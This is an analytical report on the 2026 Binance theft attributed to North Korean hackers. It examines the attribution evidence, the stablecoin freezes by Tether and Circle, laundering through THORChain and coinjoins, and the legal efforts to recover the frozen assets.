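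The agreement between TRM Labs, Chainalysis and Elliptic is weaker evidence than three independent findings would be, because all three examined the same public transfers and probably compared them with many of the same earlier thefts. They also sell tracing services, so each has a commercial reason to name a culprit quickly. However, all three have followed North Korean thefts for years, and a firm that got the largest case in the industry's history wrong would damage its reputation.

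The FBI worked with the Secret Service and the criminal investigation arm of the US tax agency, and it may have evidence that isn't on any blockchain, such as intercepted messages or the servers the hackers used, but it has not published any. Neither Radcliffe's nor Muncaster's report on the alert describes any evidence tying the listed addresses to North Korea. Some technical evidence may no longer exist because the attackers' tools deleted themselves and their traces as they ran. The fake job interviews are reminiscent of the DMM Bitcoin theft, but establishing that the same people were behind both would require details of the malicious software or the fake recruiters' accounts.

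North Korea denied involvement on 3 November. Kim Yo Jong, the sister of the country's leader, called the FBI's announcement "a trite provocation" and accused the United States of blindly linking North Korea to large cyber incidents (Kim and Kim (2026), in *North Korea denies involvement in Binance hack and criticizes FBI probe*). In the reported parts of her statement, she doesn't dispute any particular address or transfer, or suggest who else might have taken the money. North Korea has denied most such accusations and would have denied this one whether or not the accusation was true, so the denial is weak evidence either way.

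The public evidence makes North Korea by far the most likely culprit. Outsiders can check much of the route the money took, but linking the addresses to TraderTraitor still rests largely on the judgement of the analytics firms and the FBI. Elliptic itself cautions that a blockchain shows wallets, not the people who control them.

### Chinese launderers and who is moving the money

Michael Barnhart, who tracks North Korean hackers at the security company DTEX, believes that many observers mistake transfers by Chinese criminal syndicates for North Korea's own. He told Greig that TraderTraitor immediately hands stolen funds to Chinese money launderers in exchange for a lump sum or a percentage, and does so faster than other North Korean groups. The launderers then bear the risk that the funds will be frozen.

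Vaughn, by contrast, described the automated system as TraderTraitor's own. It is hard to tell from the blockchain which of them is right. A hacker can hand over an address by giving someone else its private key, which leaves no public trace. A sensible buyer would then move the coins to a new address, in case the seller had kept a copy of the key, but that transfer would look like thousands of others. Both could be partly right if the hackers ran the first swaps themselves and passed the money on afterwards.

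Chainalysis estimated that Chinese-language laundering networks handled $16.1 billion in 2025, about a fifth of all the illicit crypto laundered that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026). The Binance money would be a very big job even for them, since the roughly $3.5 billion that nobody had frozen is more than a fifth of what they handled that year. A syndicate seems unlikely to pay for all of it up front, particularly with the FBI publishing the addresses. A percentage deal or a handover in stages seems more plausible, and the bitcoin that hadn't moved by 20 November may still be in the hackers' hands.

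If Barnhart is right, we can infer less about North Korea's plans from the laundering than it appears. The burst of activity from 17 November might mean that a broker had found buyers for more bitcoin, not that anyone in Pyongyang had made a decision. The balance at the linked addresses wouldn't measure North Korea's profit either. If the launderers paid a lump sum, North Korea already has its money and only the launderers lose from a later freeze, whereas under a percentage deal both lose. The first large freezes came so quickly that the hackers may not yet have handed over the funds. Frequent freezes could still hurt North Korea in the long run, because launderers would offer less for the proceeds of the next theft.

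North Korea could accept a steep discount on the stolen funds and still gain a lot. AsiaOne puts the total stolen at about a sixth of the country's estimated gross domestic product, and Ari Redbord of TRM Labs said the thieves don't need to get much of it out to make the theft worthwhile.

An early handover would also weaken some of the evidence about who the thieves were. Launderers can work for several clients, so a wallet that turns up after both the Bitget and Binance thefts might belong to a shared launderer rather than the hackers. A shared launderer could also explain the resemblance to the Bybit laundering. The Tornado Cash withdrawals, the test and the way the thieves got into Binance came before any handover, so they are better evidence of who carried out the theft. Evidence from mid-November is more useful for finding the people now holding the money, who may be in places where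 police can reach them.

Investigators who wait for the money to reach a bank may also miss some of it. White cites a 2025 report by the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, an international group that tracks breaches of the sanctions on North Korea. The report found that the country had used stablecoins directly in deals involving military equipment and copper. The supplier in such a deal takes the tokens as payment, so North Korea doesn't need to turn them into cash.

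## Freezing the assets that could be frozen

Anyone who accepts stablecoins as payment risks having the issuer block them later. In roughly the first hour, Tether and Circle blocked about $2.4 billion of the tokens stolen from Binance, according to Ari Redbord of TRM Labs in EconoTimes' *Tether and Circle Froze About $2.4 Billion in Binance Theft Funds* (2026). That is well over the total stolen from Bybit.

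### How an issuer freezes a token

An issuer freezes tokens by sending a transaction to the token's smart contract that adds an address to the blocklist. In USDC's contract, a role called the blocklister can do this, and a listed address can neither send nor receive USDC, according to the crypto data site CryptoRank. USDT works in much the same way. *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack* (Daodu, 2026) describes a block on sending, while *How Circle and Tether Froze Billions From the Binance Hack* (Chowdhary, 2026) describes a block on both sending and receiving. The difference doesn't matter for stopping a thief, because a block on sending is enough to keep the tokens from being moved.

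The blocklist applies to addresses, not to particular tokens. If a thief forwards stolen USDT a minute before the freeze, the issuer has to find the new address and block that too. If the thief sells the USDT, its new owner may know nothing about the theft. If the thief deposits it in a DeFi lending service, it joins a shared pool, which the issuer can't block without also freezing other people's deposits. Freezes therefore work best in the short period before the stolen tokens leave the thief's first address.

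Issuers don't usually act on a victim's word alone. AMLBot's *$650,000 USDT Stolen While The Owner Was Traveling* explains that a victim first has to report the theft to the police and assemble evidence for Tether. Tether says it freezes assets when law enforcement requests it, and it also follows the US sanctions list. Circle's chief executive, Jeremy Allaire, has committed the company to freezing funds only when a court or law enforcement agency directs it to, according to Value the Markets' *Circle's CEO Justifies USDC Freeze Policy Amid Rising Criticism*.

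A freeze can last for years. In 2023 hackers stole from Multichain, a service for moving assets between blockchains. In October 2025 a New York bankruptcy court ordered Circle to keep three of the hackers' wallets on its blocklist while liquidators tried to recover $63 million in USDC (The Block's *New York judge grants relief to Multichain liquidators* (2025)).

### The first hour

The thieves tried to move the stablecoins before the issuers could freeze them, swapping $325 million worth for $285 million in ether. According to Chainalysis, they had quickly moved $500 million in stablecoins into a wallet they used for swapping. Ten minutes after the swap, which took nearly 20 minutes, they sent the remaining $175 million to other wallets, probably to avoid the blocklist. Chainalysis dates the first freezes to 5:14 p.m. Eastern time (21:14 UTC).

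The swap cost the thieves $40 million, or about 12%. According to TRM figures reported by Novaknown, they traded about 325 million USDT for about 122,300 ether. They therefore paid roughly $2,660 per ether, 13% to 16% above the market price of $2,300 to $2,350. Bitquery estimated that they lost about $119 million in all to bad prices. Arbitrage traders and bots, which profit from price differences between markets, collected about half of that.

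An ordinary seller could have avoided most of this loss by trading slowly. The thieves had to choose between $285 million in ether, which no issuer could freeze, and $325 million in stablecoins, which might soon be frozen. If their only alternative was to keep the stablecoins, selling made sense as long as they thought the chance of a freeze was above about 12%. The real chance was much higher, so they would probably have accepted a far worse price.

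Speed helped Binance at least as much. The thieves were converting about $16 million a minute. At that rate, they could have converted the $1.8 billion that Tether and Circle blocked in their first two freezes in less than two hours. They probably couldn't have sustained that rate, because each large purchase of ether raises the price of the next, but even at a much worse price they would have ended up with hundreds of millions of dollars more.

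The issuers also had to learn of the theft before they could freeze anything. Taylor Monahan, a researcher with the security collective SEAL, suspected a theft and contacted Tether at 20:38 UTC, according to Chowdhary's *How Binance, Tether and Circle froze $2.3 billion in an hour* (2026). That was 14 minutes after the main sweep. By TRM's timings, Tether made its first freeze 23 minutes later, at 21:01.

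TRM's time is 13 minutes earlier than Chainalysis's and fits better with Chowdhary's account, in which both issuers had started within half an hour of the warning. In either case, Tether acted before Binance publicly acknowledged a "potential security issue" at 21:15.

Ripple, which issues the stablecoin RLUSD, acted an hour after Tether. It froze 40.5 million RLUSD at 22:01, but the thieves had already sold 48 million. Circle was more successful, freezing 823 million USDC at 21:04. TRM identifies the tokens in the $325 million swap as USDT, which suggests that the thieves started with Tether's token and that Circle acted before they had converted much, if any, of the USDC.

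The thieves also put stablecoins into lending services. One wallet deposited 60 million USDT with the DeFi lender Aave and borrowed about 19,760 ether, then worth about $46 million, against it. A normal borrower repays the loan to get the deposit back, but a thief can keep the ether. The thieves moved another 300 million USDT into JustLend, a lending service on Tron. In total, they sold or deposited about $730 million in stablecoins before the issuers could freeze them. The issuers had frozen roughly $2.66 billion by 00:30 UTC, which by this rough count was nearly four-fifths of the stolen stablecoins.

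### What each company froze

TRM's count at 00:30 UTC on 30 October, as Novaknown reports it, gives the following breakdown.

| Who acted | First action (UTC) | Amount by 00:30 | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tether | 21:01 | About 1.77 billion USDT | 66% |
| Circle | 21:04 | 824.6 million USDC | 31% |
| Ripple | 22:01 | 40.5 million RLUSD | 1.5% |
| World Liberty Financial | 22:10 | 27.8 million USD1 | 1% |
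| Arbitrum Security Council | 00:08 | About $30 million in ether and ARB | 1% |

The Arbitrum Security Council, a committee with emergency powers over a network built on Ethereum, moved the assets out of the thieves' wallet instead of blocking them. World Liberty Financial, which issues the stablecoin USD1, also froze the USD1 still in the compromised Binance wallet. This was a sensible precaution because the thieves still had permissions over Binance's Ethereum wallet.

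Reports of how much Tether froze ranged from about $975 million to more than $1.5 billion, and Chowdhary treated the difference as unresolved. TRM's count largely explains the difference. The first freeze, of 971.1 million USDT, covered only the thieves' main receiving wallet. Tether's chief executive, Paolo Ardoino, announced a total of more than 1.567 billion USDT at about 21:25, and Tether kept freezing more addresses after that.

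Sources differ on how much Circle froze. Allaire announced at 21:18 that it had frozen more than $800 million, and TRM's count was barely higher three hours later. But *Behind Binance Hack, a Reckoning Over Who Controls Crypto* (Weeks and Kharif, 2026) puts the total at $1.1 billion, which matches the forfeiture filing. Unless TRM's count missed some of the frozen funds, Circle must have frozen more than $275 million after the night of the theft.

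One early figure for the amount Ripple froze was probably wrong. On 29 October, Reuters' *Tether, Circle freeze $2.38 billion after Binance reports security incident* (2026) quoted Binance co-founder Yi He as saying Ripple had frozen roughly $200 million, about five times what TRM counted. Stolen XRP could not account for the difference, because Ripple has no power to freeze XRP.

The US government also says it helped freeze the assets. According to Greig, the Secret Service said it worked with crypto companies and the Justice Department within minutes of the attack to "identify and freeze a significant portion" of what was stolen. Other accounts support a government role. TRM reported that Circle coordinated its freeze with law enforcement, and Weeks and Kharif report that both Binance and the US government asked the issuers to act. But EconoTimes' *Binance Says Partners Froze About $3 Billion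 in Stolen Assets After Hack* (2026) points out that the Secret Service gave no figure for its own contribution.

Two weeks later, *US authorities freeze billions in stolen Binance crypto* (Sinkewicz, 2026) credited federal authorities with freezing more than $2.7 billion. The Justice Department claimed less credit, attributing the sum to "collective U.S. government and private sector efforts" (TechRadar's *FBI seizes tools used by North Korean hackers*). Only an asset's issuer can carry out a freeze, whether officials request it or a court orders it.

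### The frozen total

| Date | Source of the count | Amount frozen |
|---|---|---|
| 29 October, 23:35 UTC | Binance | $2.54 billion |
| 30 October, 00:30 UTC | TRM Labs | $2.7 billion |
| 30 October | Chainalysis | About $2.8 billion |
| 30 October, 19:33 UTC | Binance | About $3 billion |
| 3 November | Binance | About $2.85 billion |
| 12 November | US Justice Department | More than $2.7 billion |

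The total rose during the first day as issuers found more addresses, and then Binance lowered it by about $150 million. Chowdhary's report on the 3 November update gives no reason for the change. Falling prices can't explain it, because TRM's count was almost entirely dollar stablecoins, with only about $30 million in ether and ARB. Binance may have rounded up generously on 30 October, or counted some assets twice and then corrected the mistake. The Justice Department's "more than $2.7 billion" is a minimum, so it's consistent with the later Binance figure.

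The $2.85 billion is 45% of Binance's loss. Elliptic estimated the share at about 44% of $6.43 billion, according to Basis Desk's *Tether, Circle, Arbitrum Freeze 44% of Stolen Binance Funds* (2026). The share would be 42% with TRM's figures and about 48% with Binance's figures from 30 October.

By contrast, only about $43 million, or 3% of the loss, was frozen in the weeks after the Bybit theft. Tether says it froze $9 million of that. Novaknown argues that the gap comes from the kind of assets stolen, not the quality of the response. The Bybit thieves took almost nothing but ether, while the Binance thieves took billions in tokens that have an issuer.

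This is probably most of the explanation, but issuers also have to use their power to freeze funds. The thieves who robbed Drift in the spring of 2026 took large amounts of USDC, and Circle didn't freeze it. If Tether and Circle had also frozen nothing on 29 October, the frozen share would have been under 2%.

### The dispute over issuers' power

The freezes showed that two companies can block tokens worth billions of dollars in minutes. Weeks and Kharif note that USDT and USDC make up 86% of all stablecoins in circulation. Critics object that these companies can block anyone, not just thieves. Daodu warns that an innocent person's address could be blocklisted for receiving stolen tokens in a private trade. *Stablecoin Issuer Freeze Risk and Treasury Security Management Whitepaper* (2026), a July guide for businesses from the security company BlockSec, argues that firms worry about losing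 their keys but pay much less attention to the risk of a freeze, which could do more damage to their operations.

The critics' best example is from March 2026. Circle blocked 16 business wallets without warning the owners because of a sealed order in a US civil case, according to AMLBot's *Circle Froze 16 Business Hot Wallets*. None of the owners was a known hacker or under sanctions. One of the addresses turned out to be a smart contract that connected Ethereum to another blockchain, the Internet Computer, so the freeze stopped thousands of people with no connection to the case from withdrawing USDC to Ethereum. The Blockchain Association, an industry group, called for Circle to disclose more about how it decides on freezes, according to a report carried by the exchange MEXC. Mert Mumtaz, the founder of the crypto company Helius, objected that issuers can block stablecoins in ways that nobody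 can block cash.

Within two weeks Circle faced the opposite complaint, that it acted too slowly. The Drift thieves moved about $230 million in stolen USDC without Circle blocking it, and CryptoRank cites a list of 15 thefts since 2022, totalling $420 million, in which critics make the same accusation. Tether, Circle's rival, then extended $127.5 million in funding to Drift while critics attacked Circle (Kubinec, 2026, *Tether extends $127.5 million in funding to crypto platform Drift*). Allaire replied that USDC is a regulated financial product and that following the law prevents hasty decisions under public pressure.

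Allaire's rule explains both incidents, since Circle had a court order in March and apparently no instruction from the authorities over Drift. But following the rule can still lead to bad results. A judge may seal an order without knowing that one of the addresses on it serves thousands of people, and $230 million can disappear before the police finish the paperwork. Weeks and Kharif report that until recently Circle waited for a court order, which could come too late to be useful. The Binance freeze took 40 minutes, so Circle can act quickly when law enforcement is involved from the start.

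Tether's critics mainly complain that it is inconsistent. According to Weeks and Kharif, it has let some suspect tokens move freely and held others indefinitely, and customers describe paying a fee to get theirs back. The ICIJ reported that after US authorities called Huione a money-laundering concern in May 2025, a single Huione address sent at least $1.4 billion in USDT in a matter of weeks (ICIJ, *Cryptocurrency giant Tether is wildly profitable*). Experts in that article asked whether a company as profitable as Tether should be doing more. US Senator Richard Blumenthal has demanded records from Tether about its apparent failure to stop sanctioned groups from using its tokens (Blumenthal's office, *Blumenthal Probes Tether On Its Role in Iranian Shadow Banking*).

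Tether answers by pointing to its record of cooperation with law enforcement. When it announced a separate $344 million freeze, it said it had worked with over 340 agencies on more than 2,300 cases and had frozen more than $4.4 billion.

That record doesn't show whether Tether freezes the right addresses. EMM Legal's *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?* reports that Tether blocked 4,858 addresses in 12 months and that only 3.6% of blocked addresses have ever been unblocked. The rate could be this low because nearly all the blocked addresses belonged to criminals, or because innocent owners had no practical way to appeal.

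The Binance freezes kept about $2.85 billion from the thieves, which is strong evidence that this power can do a lot of good. Waiting even another hour would have been expensive. An issuer can also undo a mistaken freeze, but it can't undo a swap into ether. But Binance was an unusually easy case, because billions of dollars were visibly leaving well-known addresses and the victim agreed that it was a theft. In harder cases, such as disputes between businesses or tokens that have already passed through several people's hands, a quick decision is more likely to hurt someone innocent.

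The Binance case also shows that how quickly a victim gets help depends heavily on who the victim is. Binance, the world's largest exchange, had help from the Secret Service and a well-connected researcher within the hour. The owner of the $650,000 in AMLBot's case had to go through the police. Tether did freeze that money, but a thief who swapped as quickly as the Binance thieves would have converted it within seconds, before Tether could freeze it.

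## Trying to block the exchange and mixing of the rest

The freezes left the thieves with roughly $3.5 billion, most of it in ether and bitcoin, which no issuer can block. But the thieves still needed other people's help to swap the coins, mix them and eventually sell them for cash. On 31 October the FBI asked the services that handle such transactions to refuse the money, but some replied that they couldn't.

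### A pause, then a rush

In the first days the thieves converted most of what they could into ether, then moved only a little of it. EconoTimes reported that by 7 November Elliptic had traced about $175 million into roughly 2,300 bitcoin, while the main ether holdings hadn't moved. This was slower than after the Bybit theft, when the launderers moved all 499,000 ether in ten days, mainly by swapping it for bitcoin.

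Over four days from 17 November, the launderers emptied five of the nine largest ether wallets linked to the theft. These were the first big transfers from those wallets since 30 October. Elliptic's daily figures appear in a Korean report by 채 (2026), *바이낸스 해킹 연계 지갑, 나흘간 이더 약 48만 개 이동…일부는 비트코인으로 교환*.

| Date | Ether moved | Bitcoin entering coinjoins |
|---|---|---|
| 17 November | 74,880 | About 480 |
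| 18 November | 78,415 | About 590 |
| 19 November | 137,602 | About 520 |
| 20 November | 197,460 | About 490 (to late morning) |
| Total | About 488,000 | About 2,080 |

The ether transfers more than doubled over the four days, while the coinjoins stayed at around 500 bitcoin a day. The launderers could move ether between their own addresses for low fees and without anyone's agreement. Coinjoins require other people's coins, which may have limited how fast the launderers could mix the bitcoin.

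Most of the 488,000 ether only moved to other addresses. The launderers swapped just 8% of it, 39,000 ether worth about $70 million, for bitcoin. That was less than 10,000 ether a day, a fifth of the pace after the Bybit theft. Elliptic thought they had split up the rest to prepare it for further laundering. Afterwards the addresses that Arkham publicly tracks held only about 225,000 ether, so anyone relying on those labels could easily have greatly overestimated how much had disappeared.

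Swapping seems to have sped up in the following week. Elliptic had reported about $245 million of swaps into bitcoin by 20 November. By 26 November more than $600 million had passed through THORChain, according to estimates by Chainalysis and Elliptic in AsiaOne. Much of that must have gone through after 20 November, unless there was a lot of double counting or a lot of earlier trading between other assets. Elliptic's caution about double counting applies here because swapping $10 million of ether for bitcoin and later swapping it back adds $20 million to the total.

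### What each service does to a trace

Independent operators run THORChain's computers, called nodes, and jointly control vaults of bitcoin, ether and other assets. A user swapping ether for bitcoin sends the ether to a vault on Ethereum. The nodes record the deposit, calculate the price and jointly sign a payment from a bitcoin vault.

This doesn't hide much, because investigators can often match the deposit with the payout. The launderers mainly gain an asset that is easier to mix. Reiner (2026) reports in InsideBitcoins that Elliptic found the new bitcoin often entered coinjoins within hours.

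When the thieves sell a large amount of ether on THORChain, it becomes cheaper there than elsewhere, so arbitrage traders buy it and sell it on an ordinary exchange. Basis Desk's *THORChain Resumes Swaps Amid North Korea Scrutiny* (2026) cites analysts who found that some suspicious-looking deposits at Binance came from these traders rather than the thieves. Some of the stolen ether may therefore have returned to Binance through the accounts of people who had paid the market price for it.

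A coinjoin does much more damage to a trace. Suppose ten people each put one bitcoin into a joint transaction, and each receives one bitcoin at a new address. An investigator can see every payment in and out, but the amounts are identical, so without other clues there is only a one-in-ten chance of matching a particular payment in with the right payment out.

The protection is weaker when one participant supplies most of the coins. If six of the ten bitcoin are stolen, an investigator who picks one of the new addresses at random has a 60% chance of finding stolen money. The launderers were putting in around 500 stolen bitcoin a day, which may have weakened their own protection. The stolen coins also make other users' coins look more suspicious.

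A coinjoin coordinator brings the participants together and assembles the transaction. Elliptic found that nearly all the coinjoins involving Binance money went through Kruw, a pseudonymous coordinator popular with users of Wasabi Wallet, a bitcoin wallet with built-in coinjoin. Kruw never holds the participants' coins, and each participant signs for their own part of the transaction.

The running totals below come from Elliptic. The figure for 16 November is the 20 November total minus the figures for the four days in the table above.

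| Up to | Bitcoin in coinjoins | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 7 November | About 88 | Not given |
| 16 November | About 230 | Not given |
| 20 November | At least 2,310 | $149 million |
| 23 November | At least 3,930 | $247 million |
| 26 November | Not given | $342 million |

From 20 to 23 November the total rose by 1,620 bitcoin, or 540 a day, and the dollar figures suggest about 500 a day after that. Reiner mistakenly treats the 2,310 bitcoin as an addition to the 3,930, which would bring the total to 6,240. CoinLab makes clear that the 2,310 is a running count from 1 November, so the 3,930 already includes it.

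The launderers had bought this bitcoin with stolen ether, XRP, SOL and other assets, and none of it was among the 18,270 coins taken directly from Binance. Converting everything at the linked addresses into bitcoin and mixing it at about 520 coins a day would take around ten weeks.

### What the missing $1.23 billion means

Elliptic has published two balances for the linked addresses. Subtracting either balance, along with the frozen funds, from Elliptic's estimate of the loss leaves a remainder.

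| Elliptic's figures | 2 November | 20 November |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen | $6.43 billion | $6.43 billion |
| Frozen or seized | $2.85 billion | $2.85 billion |
| Still at linked addresses | $3.24 billion | $2.35 billion |
| Remainder | $0.34 billion | $1.23 billion |

The $1.23 billion remainder can't be read as the amount that got away, because the calculation mixes prices from different dates. The $6.43 billion is the assets' value around the time of the theft, while the balance at the linked addresses depends on later prices. When prices fall, the balance shrinks and the remainder grows, even if nobody moves the coins.

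The fall in bitcoin's price accounts for about $243 million of the remainder on the 18,270 unmoved bitcoin. One bitcoin cost $77,784 on 2 November, according to Basis Desk's *Elliptic Flags First Bitcoin Mixing from Binance Hack* (2026), and about $64,500 on 20 November, a price implied by Elliptic's coinjoin figures. Including the ether and the other bitcoin at the linked addresses, falling prices reduced the value by about $530 million.

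Some of the rest went to other traders, through the $119 million or so that the thieves lost to bad prices.

- Remainder on 20 November: $1.23 billion
- Less the fall in ether and bitcoin prices since 2 November: $0.53 billion
- Less losses from bad trades: $0.12 billion
- Left to explain: about $0.58 billion

Even $580 million is probably too high an estimate of how much the launderers had moved where Elliptic could no longer trace it, because XRP and SOL also fell in price and the calculation ignores any price changes between the theft and 2 November. The coinjoins explain $149 million of it. Elliptic may have lost track of some of the rest, or it may have become stricter about which addresses to count. If prices recovered, the remainder would shrink even if no money were returned to Binance.

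### The request to block and the replies

The FBI made its request jointly with the Secret Service and the criminal investigation arm of the US tax agency. They asked companies and operators to block transactions "with or derived from" the listed addresses, according to Greig. The request covered exchanges, DeFi services, THORChain's node operators and the companies that connect wallet software to blockchains. Ari Redbord of TRM Labs called it "pretty extraordinary" for the FBI to single out THORChain's operators.

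It was a voluntary request, not a court order (品傳媒, *THORChain修復區塊重組漏洞 恢復多數跨鏈交換、RUNE單日漲15%*, 2026). Because it uses the words "derived from", complying would also require tracing each deposit back through earlier transfers, not just checking a list. This could block the arbitrage traders, who hold ether derived from the theft but had no part in it.

Chad Barraford, a THORChain co-founder, replied the same day that node operators had only public information, which the police could get without a subpoena. 品傳媒's *川普：若證實北韓犯下幣安駭案將與北韓交涉 THORChain回應FBI封鎖呼籲* (2026) relays an objection from the news site TokenPost that his reply doesn't address the FBI's request. The FBI had asked operators to stop transactions, but Barraford was talking about access to data.

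JP Thor, another co-founder, said on 1 November that nobody knows who all the node operators are, and that any who dislike how the network is run can leave. In a video on 26 November, Barraford said 98% of trading on THORChain was for people's "own individual financial freedom and liberty", and that criminals would use something else if it shut down.

Symbiosis, another service for swapping assets between blockchains, was among the platforms that said they were decentralised and could not stop anyone's transactions. Reuters could not reach Kruw for comment, but Elliptic's Tom Robinson said that the coordinator "refuses to block funds such as these".

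### Could they have blocked the money?

THORChain stopped most of its trading on the day of the FBI's request, for an unrelated reason. At 11:34 UTC on 31 October, Ethereum replaced one block of its record, which erased a deposit of 10 ether that THORChain had already counted. The swap for that deposit then failed because its price condition wasn't met, and THORChain refunded ether it had never received. An automatic safety check detected the shortfall, worth about $23,000, and paused trading in ether. New swaps on most other networks also stopped.

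Node operators reopened the networks one at a time on 3 November, starting with Bitcoin Cash, Dogecoin, Litecoin and Zcash, then bitcoin, and finally ether and Tron. The ether route had been closed for about 80 hours. The day before, Jonty, the founder of Pangolin Intelligence, had warned that operators who voted to restart would knowingly be helping to launder billions of dollars, according to Basis Desk. THORChain's token, RUNE, rose about 15% after the restart.

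The outage suggests that the swaps could have been stopped. Operators can close individual networks, and they chose to reopen ether while the FBI's request still stood. A day later they were still limiting trading and the signing of outgoing payments on Solana, BNB Smart Chain and Cosmos Hub (EconoTimes' *THORChain Limits Trading and Outbound Signing on Three Networks* (2026)). THORChain states on its website that it does not "censor" transactions or check customers' identities, which sounds more like a policy than a technical limit.

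But closing the ether route would have blocked everyone who wanted to swap ether, and no single operator could have made the whole network refuse only the thieves. A selective block would need enough operators to agree on the same rules. A blocklist could presumably reach them through the software updates they regularly install (14 nodes still had to upgrade on 4 November). The operators would then have to decide whose list to trust and how often to update it, and many of them joined a network that promises not to use one. I think "won't" describes the operators as a group better than "can't", though "can't" is fair for any one of them.

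Chainflip, a competing service, says it screens deposits for illicit funds, although it has admitted to gaps in its checks. Screening is therefore possible on at least some such services. Only about $5 million of the stolen money went through Chainflip during the transfers of 19 and 20 November, according to the data firm Onchain Lens. This doesn't prove that its screening worked, because the launderers may have preferred THORChain's prices or capacity.

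Symbiosis is harder to judge, because "decentralised" can describe either a program that nobody can change or a network whose operators sign every payment and could stop doing so. Testing its claim would require knowing who signs its payouts, who can pause it and who can change its software.

Kruw has less control over the money than THORChain's operators but may have an easier time refusing it. The coordinator never holds the coins, so it can't freeze or return them. But it assembles the transaction, so it has to know which coins are going in and could leave some out. The FBI's October list was out of date by then, so a useful check would need regularly updated tracing data. The launderers could still look for another coordinator if this one refused them, but nearly all the mixing went through it, which suggests that they would have had trouble replacing it quickly.

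#### Fees and legitimate use

TRM Labs estimated that THORChain earned up to $1 million in fees from swaps of the stolen funds, or roughly 0.17% if about $600 million was swapped. On 20 November alone, THORChain handled $239 million in swaps and took in $243,000 from all its users, according to 채. The people who share this income have a financial reason to keep the ether route open, even if they sincerely believe in uncensored trading.

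Barraford's 98% figure can't be right for the weeks after the theft. If the $600 million were only 2% of trading, THORChain would have had to handle $30 billion. Even at the unusually high volume of 20 November, that would have taken about four months, and Barraford was speaking four weeks after the theft. The figure might be right over THORChain's whole history, but the FBI was asking about what was happening at the time.

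At the other extreme, Jonty estimated that laundering made up more than 99% of THORChain's volume on days tied to TraderTraitor's major thefts, but he published no data. Elliptic counted about $70 million of ether swapped for bitcoin from 17 to 20 November. Even if all of it had gone through on the 20th, it would have been 29% of that day's volume. Counting other stolen assets and the arbitrage trades that follow a large sale would raise the share, but 99% still looks too high for that day.

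#### Would the launderers have gone elsewhere?

Barraford is probably right that some of them would. They had already used services on 16 blockchains, and there are other ways to swap ether for bitcoin. But the alternatives may be slower, more expensive or more likely to refuse the money. Chainalysis found that the October outage delayed the laundering because it closed most of THORChain's routes to all users, including North Korean launderers.

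But the outage can't explain the whole pause, because the largest holdings didn't move for another two weeks after the ether route reopened on 3 November. The launderers may have been waiting for attention to fade or for buyers to come forward. A longer closure would have been a much better test of how much they depended on THORChain.

Exchanges that obey the law could also make THORChain less useful to the launderers, who get a good price there partly because arbitrage traders buy their ether and take it to exchanges. If exchanges held those deposits for checking, the traders would want a bigger discount and the launderers would receive less bitcoin. Exchanges could do this without THORChain's consent, but the traders would bear much of the cost.

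### Turning it into cash

On 7 November Elliptic believed that the thieves had turned little of the stolen money into spendable funds, and on 20 November it still put the share at a very small part of the total. By 26 November researchers thought the launderers were closer to cashing out but had more steps to take. Elliptic expected them to swap the remaining ether for bitcoin, then sell it through exchanges or over-the-counter brokers, who arrange large private trades.

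The Bybit launderers swapped their ether in ten days but took months to turn the proceeds into cash. Redbord expected the Binance laundering to take months or even years.

Elliptic also thought North Korean operatives probably still controlled the assets that hadn't moved, which would fit a handover in stages. The 18,270 bitcoin may have been waiting for brokers who could handle that much.

The lack of visible cash-outs is only moderately reassuring, because the last stage of laundering often leaves little trace on a blockchain. RUSI's *North Korea turns to crime networks, mules to launder stolen crypto* (August 2026) describes proceeds moving through organised crime networks, human intermediaries and "cash-based systems". A broker might accept bitcoin at an unlabelled address and hand over cash in another country. A tracer would see only a transfer between unknown wallets. Elliptic's low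 estimate is plausible given how much money it could still see at linked addresses, but investigators would need bank records, informants or arrests to know how much of the rest the thieves had already spent.

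## Getting frozen assets back

The freezes stopped about $2.85 billion from moving, but a freeze doesn't return anything to Binance. Most of the frozen tokens are still at the thieves' addresses, and Binance doesn't have the keys. Getting them back depends on an issuer, a court, a government or, on some blockchains, the people who vote on changes to the software.

### From frozen to recovered

An issuer can cancel the frozen tokens and give the owner new ones. Suppose a company has issued 1,000 tokens backed by $1,000, and a thief holds 100 of them at a blocked address. If the company cancels those 100 and issues 100 to the victim, there are still 1,000 tokens backed by $1,000. But if it issued the new tokens and later unblocked the old ones, it would owe $1,100.

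Tether's Ethereum contract has a function that destroys a blocked address's balance. Circle can't move the original USDC, according to *Circle Could Mint $1.17B in USDC After Binance Hack* (2026), so it would have to create replacements and make sure the old tokens never circulate again.

An issuer that gives Binance new tokens to replace the frozen ones on its own judgement might have to pay twice if a court later finds that some of the old tokens belonged to a trader who had bought them in good faith. The issuers and custodians holding the frozen assets wanted a formal legal basis before returning them, according to Basis Desk's *Binance Wins Abu Dhabi Court Order to Recover Frozen Hack Assets* (2026). Stablecoin issuers also have little financial reason to hurry, since they normally keep the interest on their reserves. At an illustrative 3% interest rate, the reserves behind $1.17 billion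 in frozen USDC would earn about $35 million a year.

A court can decide who owns the frozen assets and order whoever controls them to hand them over. This is simplest when an exchange or custodian has the keys. If the assets are stablecoins at the thief's own address, the court would have to order the issuer to cancel and reissue them. A government can also take ownership through forfeiture and then pass the assets to the victim.

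### The US claim to the stolen USDC

On 23 November, US prosecutors filed a civil forfeiture case in the federal court in Washington, DC. Civil forfeiture is a claim against property, so it can go ahead even if no hacker is arrested. The case covers $1.17 billion in USDC on 18 blockchains, and Circle has agreed to create replacement tokens if the prosecutors win, according to Bureaucracy Times' *DOJ Seeks $1.17 Billion in Stolen Cryptocurrency* (2026).

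Most of the $1.2 billion was probably frozen by court order rather than held in an FBI wallet, although some reports made it sound as if the government already had the money. Law360's *FBI Seizes $1.2B In Crypto Tied To Binance Heist* relays an FBI statement of 12 November that it had seized more than $1.2 billion. But the U.S. Department of Justice later described the USDC in the forfeiture case as assets under "restraint", and Bureaucracy Times notes that the court filings involve cryptocurrency outside the government's direct control.

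If the government won the case, the United States would own the USDC, not Binance. Binance would then have to get the money from the government, unless it had already persuaded the court that it owned the USDC. Others who say they own some of the tokens can also file claims. The department has described the case as part of an effort to help Binance recover its assets, and one of its officials said it wanted victims to "remain at the forefront of our work". That makes an eventual return likely, but the department has not committed to an amount or a date. The court had not ruled by 24 November, according to Stone.

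### The Abu Dhabi order

Binance also obtained a worldwide freezing order on 18 November from the courts of Abu Dhabi Global Market (ADGM), a financial centre that applies English law. Malinga reported that the law firm Gibson Dunn described it as potentially the largest publicly known order of its kind.

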